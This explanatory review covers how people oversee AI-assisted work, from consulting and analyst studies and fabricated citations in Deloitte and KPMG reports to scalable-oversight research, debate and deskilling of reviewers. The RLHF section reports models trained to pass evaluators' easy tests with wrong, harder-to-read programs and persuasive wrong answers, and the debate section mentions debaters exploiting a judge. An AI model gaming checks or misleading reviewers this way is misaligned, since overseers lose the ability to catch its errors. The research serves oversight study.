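When consultants used GPT-4, the share of wrong recommendations more than doubled, from about 16% to 35%. Unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the increase, because the firm uses cases of this type to select its consultants. The guidance didn't reduce errors and may have increased them, although the difference between the GPT-4 groups with and without it could be due to chance. Consultants with less time at the firm were about 12 percentage points less likely to be right, but that figure combines people with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether experience helped consultants avoid the model's mistake.

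A manager who read only the finished recommendation would have had little chance of catching the error. Business students and consultants outside the experiment, none of whom knew the right answer, scored the recommendations for coherence. They gave wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 about 7 and right ones written without it about 6. A reviewer would have had to read the interviews to see that the better-argued recommendation was wrong.

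The researchers chose this one case because GPT-4 would fail at it, so the results don't show how often AI harms ordinary consulting work. GPT-4 is also outdated, and current models would probably solve the case. But consultants still have to work out which tasks a newer model handles badly, and the BCG consultants couldn't tell this from how hard a task seemed.

Other research conflicts on who gains most from AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study of customer support in which less skilled workers gained and skilled ones barely did, and a study of law exams in which weak students improved greatly while strong ones did worse. Among small-business owners in Kenya, by contrast, strong performers benefited from AI advice and weak ones tended to do worse when they followed it. This may be because a business owner has to choose which advice suits the business, while a support worker can often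 use a good suggestion as it is. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, also found that people who taught themselves a technical subject did better on average with a language model, but the benefits were uneven.

### Financial analysts with more evidence and less accurate forecasts

The people who designed the consulting case also wrote its answer key. Researchers can check stock analysts' forecasts more independently, by comparing them with the earnings per share that companies later report. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, used reported earnings to study what happened after FactSet, a financial data provider, introduced an AI assistant called Mercury in December 2023. Mercury answers questions in plain language from FactSet's databases and draws charts, and existing subscribers got it at no extra cost.

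The researchers collected reports published between January 2022 and October 2024, which gave them 46,853 pairs of a report and a company. They identified the reports that cited FactSet and calculated

effect = (change in FactSet reports after the launch) − (change in other reports over the same period)

This removes any trend that affected all analysts equally, such as the spread of ChatGPT. By this measure, FactSet reports drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods. They were also more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement.

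But the forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts. Xue and colleagues define accuracy as

accuracy = (median error of recent forecasts − this analyst's error) / standard deviation of the recent errors

where the recent forecasts are those that analysts made for the same company in the past 90 days. Suppose their median error is 10 cents a share, with a standard deviation of 4 cents. An analyst who misses by 8 cents scores 0.5. The researchers estimate that accuracy fell by 0.157, which in this example means missing by about another 0.6 cents. The average score in the sample was 0.435, since a new forecast can use more recent information than older ones. The fall is therefore equal to about a third of the usual advantage of a new forecast.

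The analysts were working in their own field, and their teams averaged 16.5 years in the job. The loss of accuracy was concentrated among teams that followed many companies, had few members or revised forecasts for two or more companies on the same day. Other teams showed little or no loss. Xue and colleagues conclude that the assistant found more evidence than busy analysts had time to check and reconcile. FactSet reports also contained more conflicting signals after the assistant's launch, and those with more of them had less accurate forecasts.

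The other possibility is that the additional evidence was poor. To test this, the researchers trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict earnings from the same kind of information. It received 66 inputs, including counts of the positive and negative signals in each report, the company's past results, and the median and mean of recent forecasts. The program predicted earnings slightly better than the analysts overall, and its accuracy did not fall for FactSet reports after the launch, even where busy analysts had done worse. If the evidence had deteriorated, the program's predictions should have become less accurate too.

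This test is weaker than it sounds because the program could have relied mainly on other analysts' recent forecasts, which are a good guide to earnings, and ignored bad evidence in the report. It also received only counts of signals, so it may have been unable to distinguish invented figures from real ones. Running it without those forecasts would be more informative. A more direct test found that the positive and negative signals in FactSet reports predicted changes in earnings about as well as before. The differences between busy and less busy teams are probably the best evidence for the attention explanation, because poor evidence alone should have harmed both.

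The researchers could see which reports cited FactSet but not who used Mercury, so some of those reports may have involved no AI. Analysts chose whether to cite FactSet, and the share of reports citing it rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the reports citing it may have changed in other ways too. The researchers ran the same analysis on reports citing Bloomberg and two other data providers and found no similar changes. This makes an industry-wide cause unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a change in who used FactSet or what they used it for.

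An earlier study seems to conflict with this finding. Bertomeu and colleagues studied Italian analysts during the country's month-long ban on ChatGPT in 2023, and their results suggest that access to the chatbot improves forecasts. Xue and colleagues think the results differ because analysts mostly use ChatGPT for routine work such as summarising, which frees their attention, while Mercury gives them more material to assess. If they are right, the two results are compatible, but neither study compared both kinds of tool among the same analysts.

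### The Deloitte report for the Australian government

A consultant's report often can't be checked against a later result such as reported earnings, so the client depends heavily on the firm's own checks. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for 440,000 Australian dollars to review the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, was 237 pages long, according to Fortune (2025).

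On 22 August a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of errors that a welfare academic had found. Emails released by the department show that the list included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. The report cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title and used it to support a point about designing software in modules, but the article argued against imposing excessive conditions on people who receive benefits.

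Newsday (2025) identified the academic as Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney. According to Accounting Times, he had found more than a dozen fabricated items attributed to his colleagues. Anyone could have used a library catalogue to find that Crawford's books didn't exist, but Rudge knew his colleagues' work well enough to be suspicious in the first place. Catching the misuse of Carney's article took more knowledge, because a reviewer would have had to read the article and understand its argument. The report also contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, which a reviewer could have caught by searching the judgment for it.

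Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September, later released by the Department of Finance. The employment department had agreed to AI being used to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff had also used AI to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. They had given the tool a full list of sources, so the job must have looked clerical. Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

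In an October letter, Deloitte's Australian chief executive apologised and gave a less favourable account, acknowledging that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The last review by the client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, was also hurried. On 1 July its staff agreed to send comments by the end of the next day.

The department demanded the return of the final instalment of 97,587 dollars, about 22% of the fee. Finance officials confirmed the refund at a Senate hearing, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). They also acknowledged learning of the errors from the media.

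Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, but the department had warned that the errors could undermine both. Judging who was right takes more expertise than discovering that a cited book does not exist, because someone has to work out which recommendations depended on the faulty sources and whether other evidence supports them. The report was corrected again even after Deloitte's second review, under its chief risk officer. The department published the revised report in October and replaced it with another corrected version in February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

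### False claims about named companies

In June 2026 the accounting firm KPMG withdrew a report on companies' use of AI agents. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*, reports that several organisations had called the report's claims about them untrue. For example, the report described an Emirates chatbot that could change passengers' bookings by itself, but the airline's assistant dated from 2023 and could not change bookings. Employees of these organisations could reject such claims without expertise in AI, as long as they knew what their own employer did.

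Гоменюк reports that GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked the report's 45 citations and found that only five pointed to a genuine source. Another 28 altered real titles and added invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but anyone can repeat the check. At five minutes per citation, a junior employee could have checked all 45 in under four hours.

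Two months later, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* described similar problems in several reports by another large accounting firm. These cases can't show how common such errors are, because they became public only after someone checked the claims. False claims about a company that never reads the report, or made-up citations to a scholar nobody consults, may go unnoticed for much longer.

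By the time KPMG withdrew its report, some of the report's false claims had also reached ChatGPT and Gemini. If a reviewer had asked a chatbot to check one of those claims, it might have confirmed the claim based on the same report.

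## Judging answers the reviewer could not have produced

Companies that develop language models, much like clients who buy a consultant's report, depend on reviewers to judge work that the reviewers could not always have produced. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company pays people to rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The company then trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer a convincing mistake to a clumsy right answer, the training makes convincing mistakes more common. This becomes more likely as models' answers go beyond what their raters know. Research on how to prevent it is called scalable oversight.

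### Whether checking is easier than producing

RLHF works because people can usually judge an answer faster than they can write a good one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, start from this premise but expect it to fail once even seasoned experts can't reliably assess what a model writes. For checking to be the easier task, four things have to be true:

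1. Right and wrong answers differ in some way that a reviewer can observe.
2. The reviewer knows what to look for.
3. Looking takes less time or skill than working out the answer.
4. The AI system has not learned to write wrong answers that pass the same inspection.

All four roughly held for some participants in an experiment reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). Participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. One reliable method was to ask an AI assistant for a quotation containing the answer, then search the story for it. The search would lead the reader to the right page if the quotation was real and find nothing if the assistant had invented it.

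The second condition fails in an example from McAleese and colleagues. Someone asks for a function that opens files only if they are in the folder `/safedir`, and the model writes code that, simplified, looks like this:

```python
if os.path.abspath(path).startswith("/safedir"):
    return open(path)
```

A reviewer who tries one file in the folder and one somewhere else will see the function handle both correctly. But `/safedir_private/keys.txt` also starts with `/safedir`, so the function would open that too. A reviewer can test this in seconds, but will only do so if they have thought of this case.

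### Training a model to pass the check

Training itself may cause the fourth condition to fail. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

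After RLHF the models were right about as often as before, but people accepted many more of their wrong answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In a pilot of the programming task, the students had written only two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. After this training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's typically failed the first. The trained model's code was also harder to read, which made the students depend more on their tests. They spent slightly longer checking its programs and still made more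 mistakes.

The results on stories are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that during training it cut the stories too short for the model to work out the answer in about 87% of cases. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators. Wen's team told them the limited information was part of the design, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

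People did accept more wrong answers, but the story experiment is weak evidence of how often normal training has this effect. The programming result is stronger evidence, although the code also cut off about a third of those problems. The reward in the programming experiment was crude, but it matched the students' verdicts almost as closely as the students matched one another. A model trained to satisfy reviewers who run two easy tests will probably learn to pass those tests.

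### Non-experts, a model and an answer key

To find out whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, researchers need to know the right answers when the supervisors don't. In 2021, Cotra proposed a method for this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from the experts, who judge the result only at the end.

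Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version that used an existing answer key instead of the experts. One group answered exam questions from many subjects, and another answered the story questions with the five-minute limit. Both groups could chat with the assistant however they liked, and saw the correct answer after each question.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
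| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, a result that most later experiments failed to find. The participants had learned where the model was weak. They mostly trusted it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation in between, to expose inconsistencies.

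They also became too confident. When the combined vote on an exam question was at the scale's maximum confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they didn't know enough to question it.

The table leaves out one person from each group of five, because both scored too well without the assistant to count as non-experts. The person in the exam group scored 84% and the person in the story group 89%, and each beat the combined vote of four people who had the assistant. Results from two people picked out afterwards are weak evidence, and Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating. Still, finding the right reviewer may sometimes help more than giving an ordinary one an assistant.

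### Critiques written by a model

A reviewer who would never have thought of `/safedir_private` can easily test it once someone mentions it. AI-written critiques rely on this: a model lists possible errors in an answer, and the reviewer checks each one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports an early test in which people with a model's critiques found more flaws in about the same time, although most of the additional flaws were minor.

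McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code. Contractors put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least one time in three. The contractors then rated several AI critiques against the description, judging whether each one caught the bug, invented bugs that weren't there or complained about trivial problems. The researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings.

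CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, although the contractors typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries.

The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critique caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. With a good critic, the human reviewer mainly lowers the false-alarm rate, and a bug the critic misses will probably get through.

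### A debate before a less informed judge

A critic might also mislead the reviewer, and a reviewer who knows little about the subject may not notice. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a second AI system should argue back. A typical debate works like this:

1. Researchers take a question with two possible answers and assign each answer to one of two copies of a model.
2. Both copies write an argument, read each other's, and reply for a fixed number of rounds.
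3. A judge who knows less than the debaters reads the exchange and picks an answer.

If developers use debate in training, they reward the winner. They hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, in which case the judge would have to follow the dispute but wouldn't need to know the subject.

The early experiments compared debate with "consultancy", in which one AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. According to the summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were more accurate with debate, and human judges with a single adviser often went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. But in several of those experiments, the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not read, and debate did not consistently help when they lacked that advantage.

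An adviser who is wrong half the time is also a weak standard of comparison, because a good model asked for its honest view is right much more often. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which human judges did no better overall with the aids tested than they did by consulting a leading model. Its authors knew of no published experiment in which such an aid had done better.

Debate has had some success since then. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges of disputed factual claims reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, and AI judges given human-like profiles reached 78.5%. The newest large experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), involved 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technical topics. About half started with a false belief about their topic, such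 as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Participants chose between two more specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028), but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more wrong answers to correct. The percentages suggest that this group had about 90 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten points around 57.6%. Its final accuracy may therefore have been little better than a coin toss. Combining several judges' votes helped somewhat. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time, but discussion among the judges added nothing.

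Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. On these topics, GPT-5.2 judged much more accurately without a debate than people did after reading one.

Debate might still be useful for training models, even if it adds little to a single decision. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debate made a model less likely to exploit flaws in its reward, but another in which debaters learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a comparison of several oversight methods in which debate did best, but every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

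### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Instead of helping people judge everything, a developer can let an AI system decide the cases it is confident about and send people the rest. The effect on accuracy is

change = share sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on them)

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) improved accuracy by having people judge the cases their AI system was least confident about. The system checked whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed. Overall, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the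 AI only 60.5%. Using people's answers for those sentences, 14.6% of the total, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This slightly overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold based on how well it did on the same sentences.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on a much wider range of questions, including graduate-level science, long texts and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the 952 test questions correctly, while the majority vote of people was correct on 49.9%. Sending people the doubtful cases raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance.

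One reason is that questions that were hard for the model were often hard for people too. On 122 questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, while individual people were right 28.4% of the time. The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| Accuracy on the 122 questions | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
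|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People shown the two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Change | +17.4 points (p = 0.006) | +5.3 points (p = 0.21) |

The 17.4-point gain is less useful than it looks, because people shown the two answers were barely more accurate overall than the model (38.3% against 37.7%). On questions the model got right, people could only match it or do worse. Showing them the two answers reduced the harm, but they still got 39% of these questions wrong. They could improve on the model only on the 76 questions it got wrong. Across all the questions, they would correct about 19 of the model's errors and lose about 18 of its right answers.

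People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. This looks like over-reliance, though the evidence is weaker than the two p-values suggest. The two gains differ by 12 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points by a rough calculation, so the difference could be due to chance.

The benefit was also small because a model can be confidently wrong, and then no person sees the case. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing cases perfectly could have raised accuracy to nearly 78%. The missed opportunity was clearest in the conversations about deception, where the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right judgements from its wrong ones. In one set of conversations, people noticed when an assistant tried to coax an email address out of a user, while the model was better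 at noticing suspicious links. Sending people the cases that involve social manipulation might therefore work better than sending them those where the model is unsure.

Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into parts and give people the parts it was unsure about. This failed completely on deception. The model split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

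All of these participants were lay people recruited online, and specialists would surely have done better on the science questions. The kind of help also matters. When Jain and colleagues showed people the search results and evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Showing the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led people to rely on it too much. Doctors who saw a model's answer beside its sources often read a passage as support for a wrong answer, and withholding the answer may prevent that. But the benefit of showing evidence disappeared as Jain's raters gained practice.

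### Experts who could see the right mark

Reviewers can leave an error in place even when they have all the knowledge they need to correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that had already received 5 out of 10, and gave them a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 for teachers who saw four correct answers and 2 for those who saw one. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the 5 came from a colleague, and told the rest that it came from an AI system.

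When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks missed the fair one by an average of 1.38 points when they thought a colleague had given the 5, and by 1.58 when they thought an AI had. That gap is about 14%, but Goulas and colleagues estimate it at 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the 5 was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference.

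The label therefore had a small effect. Most of the error remained even when teachers thought they were correcting a colleague, so much of it probably came from seeing any mark at all, or from teachers' own ideas about fair grading. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they considered it competent, but this is hard to accept because teachers in the study rated the AI as less able than the colleague.

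The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had a higher degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. A school that picked the teachers most confident with technology to check AI grading might not get its most sceptical reviewers.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing AI ratings of teaching videos also missed many errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, a sensitivity (d') of about 1.1. They caught 51% of the false positives but 40% of the false negatives. Radiologists similarly found it easier to dismiss a false mark than to find a cancer the software had missed.

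## Colonoscopy: whether reviewers keep their skill

An afternoon's experiment can measure how well people check an AI system's work, but not whether they will still check it as well after years of using the system. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes over the routine work that kept operators skilled, but still relies on them to monitor the machine and step in when something goes wrong. She argued that they therefore need more training than before.

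Researchers use the term "deskilling" for losing the ability to work unaided. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried that over-reliance on AI would cost them their skills. The most direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where researchers have measured how well doctors work without AI after getting used to it.

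### Nineteen Polish endoscopists

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video and mark anything that looks like a growth. The endoscopist decides whether each mark is right and still has to spot the growths the software misses. In one randomised trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

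*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021, in a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The comparison leaves out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

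| Centre | Adenoma found, before AI | Adenoma found without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| All (1,443 patients) | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The overall fall of 6.0 percentage points is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009), although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5. Endoscopists still found about six advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, per 100 colonoscopies, so the growths they stopped finding were probably mostly lower-risk.

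### Why the fall may not be lost skill

The share of patients with a detected adenoma depends on how many patients have one and how well the endoscopist looks. On 1 January 2022, midway through the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for the rest of the year. The centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The additional patients may have been at lower risk. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference, but the researchers didn't know why 37% of patients were examined.

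Even with AI switched on, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the centres had AI. The later patients could have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists could have got worse and the software made up for about half of the loss. A comparison with similar centres that had no AI in the same months would help to decide between these explanations. If the detection rate at those centres had fallen just as much, AI would be very unlikely to be the cause.

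Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. But that would normally raise rates at the weaker centres, and rates fell at all four. Still, much of the evidence for a decline comes from Centre 3. At the other three centres combined, the rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

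If AI did cause the fall, it may have changed the endoscopists' habits without reducing their ability. They knew when the software was off, and they may have searched less carefully without its marks after getting used to them. A change of habit seems more likely than lost ability, because someone with decades of experience is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Either way, more adenomas would be missed, but a reminder might fix a habit, while lost ability would take retraining.

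van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the paper's title, offer a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. Endoscopists who trust the software to notice growths may spend more of their attention on exposing all of the bowel wall. The letter recommends scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori stress that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

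### A Norwegian trial that took the software away again

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more.

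The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) that they judged by eye to be 5 millimetres or larger. This measure is quick because it doesn't need a laboratory, but it excludes the smallest polyps, which make up many of the extra ones found with AI.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
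| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group found more polyps with AI. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between endoscopists, the group's detection rate was practically the same in the first phase and the last, when AI had been removed. The unadjusted rate was higher in the last phase, but three of the seven endoscopists, all of whom had started below the group's average, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in that phase. The experienced group showed no significant change at any point.

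The trial could easily have missed a moderate loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues planned 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. The standard formula requires about 1,370 per phase for that, so their number is enough only if the two groups are combined. The number of colonoscopies they actually had gave them a roughly 90% chance of detecting a six-point fall like the Polish one in the experienced group, and 60% in the inexperienced group. The inexperienced endoscopists also had about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, and what they learned could have hidden a loss.

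The experienced endoscopists may have relied little on the AI to begin with. The software didn't raise their detection rate, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. People who mostly ignore an aid keep practising, so their results are weak evidence about people who depend on one.

The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. A temporary effect would fit a change of habit. But the studies may not conflict, since the difference between their estimates for experienced endoscopists could be due to chance (p of about 0.07, by a rough calculation).

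Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura, Kudo and Ide, in which detection without AI did not decline after clinics introduced AI. Endoscopists who already had high detection rates improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But endoscopists can improve a good deal in three years for other reasons, so the study doesn't show that AI left their skill unharmed.

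Some older studies of pilots suggest that practice matters. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flight practice predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. In another study, pilots who relied on automation kept their ability to handle the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Reviewing an AI system's analysis is mostly thinking, so that skill may fade faster than a manual one would.

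### How a better automated check can leave weaker reviewers

Gan and Gan show that a well-run organisation could let its reviewers' skill decline deliberately. In their model, three sources of evidence help to tell wrong findings from right ones: what anyone could notice without special training, what the reviewer's expertise adds, and what an automated check adds. Each source works like a noisy measurement. When independent measurements are combined, their precisions add up, and precision is proportional to the square of the sensitivity index d'. So

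total d'² = baseline + expertise + automated check

In one of their examples, the baseline is 0.25, expertise adds 2.46 and the automated check adds 6.25. The total is 8.96, which makes d' about 2.99. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, reviewers catch 91.1% of errors. Without the automated check, the total is 2.71 and they catch 50.0%.

More evidence usually brings smaller and smaller gains. The table applies the formula to the same amount of expertise with progressively better automated checks.

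| Automated check's own d'² | Errors caught without expertise | Errors caught with expertise | Gain from expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 50.0% | 37.4 points |
| 2.25 | 47.5% | 72.0% | 24.5 points |
| 6.25 | 81.7% | 91.1% | 9.4 points |
| 16 | 99.1% | 99.6% | 0.5 points |

Keeping reviewers in practice costs money because people do some of the work more slowly than a machine would. An organisation with the best automated check gains only half a percentage point from that spending while the check works. The reviewers' expertise is as valuable as ever when the check fails, but if failures are rare, the organisation may sensibly decide not to maintain that expertise.

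Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that each minimise the combined cost of training, practice and missed errors. The percentages below come from this simulation, not from measurements of real reviewers.

| Automated check | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while the check works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
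| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The exact figures depend on assumptions that Gan and Gan chose for illustration, such as a loss of 15% of expertise per period. Over a long simulated history, the organisation with the best check still missed fewer errors than the one with the weakest (8.8% compared with 15.0%), but its reviewers were much worse when the check failed and they were needed most. That matters more if errors tend to arrive when the check fails, for example because a software update both breaks the check and introduces bugs.

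An organisation can avoid this by requiring reviewers to catch at least half of errors without the automated check. In the simulation, this requirement added nothing to the costs of the organisations with the two weaker checks and about 15% to the costs of the one with the best check. Organisations that don't bear the full harm of their mistakes have less reason to pay for expertise. With the intermediate check, an organisation that bore only 30% of the harm kept so little expertise that its reviewers caught 23% of errors when the check failed, instead of 50%.

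Reviewers can also reject more findings during a failure. If the organisation with the best check accepted a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, its reviewers would at first catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. This works only where temporarily holding back correct findings does little harm.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

Retraining takes time, so an organisation that starts it when the automated check fails has to rely on existing skill in the meantime. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their expertise each period, and training begun at the failure first helps four periods later. If the work requires expertise of 1 and the reviewers start with exactly that, they have 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 in the following three periods, which is too little. To have 1 left in the last of them, they must start with

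1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

They then have 1.372, 1.235, 1.111 and 1.000 in the four periods before the training helps. In general, the starting amount is the requirement divided by qᴸ⁻¹, where q is the share of expertise that survives each period and L is the number of periods before training helps.

The reserve is measured in d'², so a 37% larger reserve doesn't mean reviewers catch 37% more errors. Suppose reviewers must always catch at least 90% of errors with 5% false alarms. With the same baseline of 0.25, they would need to catch about 96% when the check fails. If they started at 90%, they would catch about 81% by the fourth period.

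This calculation is cautious because it assumes that reviewers learn nothing from checking everything themselves during the failure. If this checking keeps them in practice, or qualified help arrives sooner, they need a smaller reserve. They may need none if the organisation can stop the work until the check is running again.

### Measuring the skill with planted errors

To use the formula, an organisation has to know how good its reviewers are without the automated check and how quickly their skill declines. Natural errors may be too rare to measure this. In one test in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which studied AI reviewers of short financial briefs, all 120 drafts were fully correct, so the planned comparison was impossible. For other tests, the researchers planted one wrong figure in a brief, such as a figure from an earlier quarter or another company, or one with two digits swapped.

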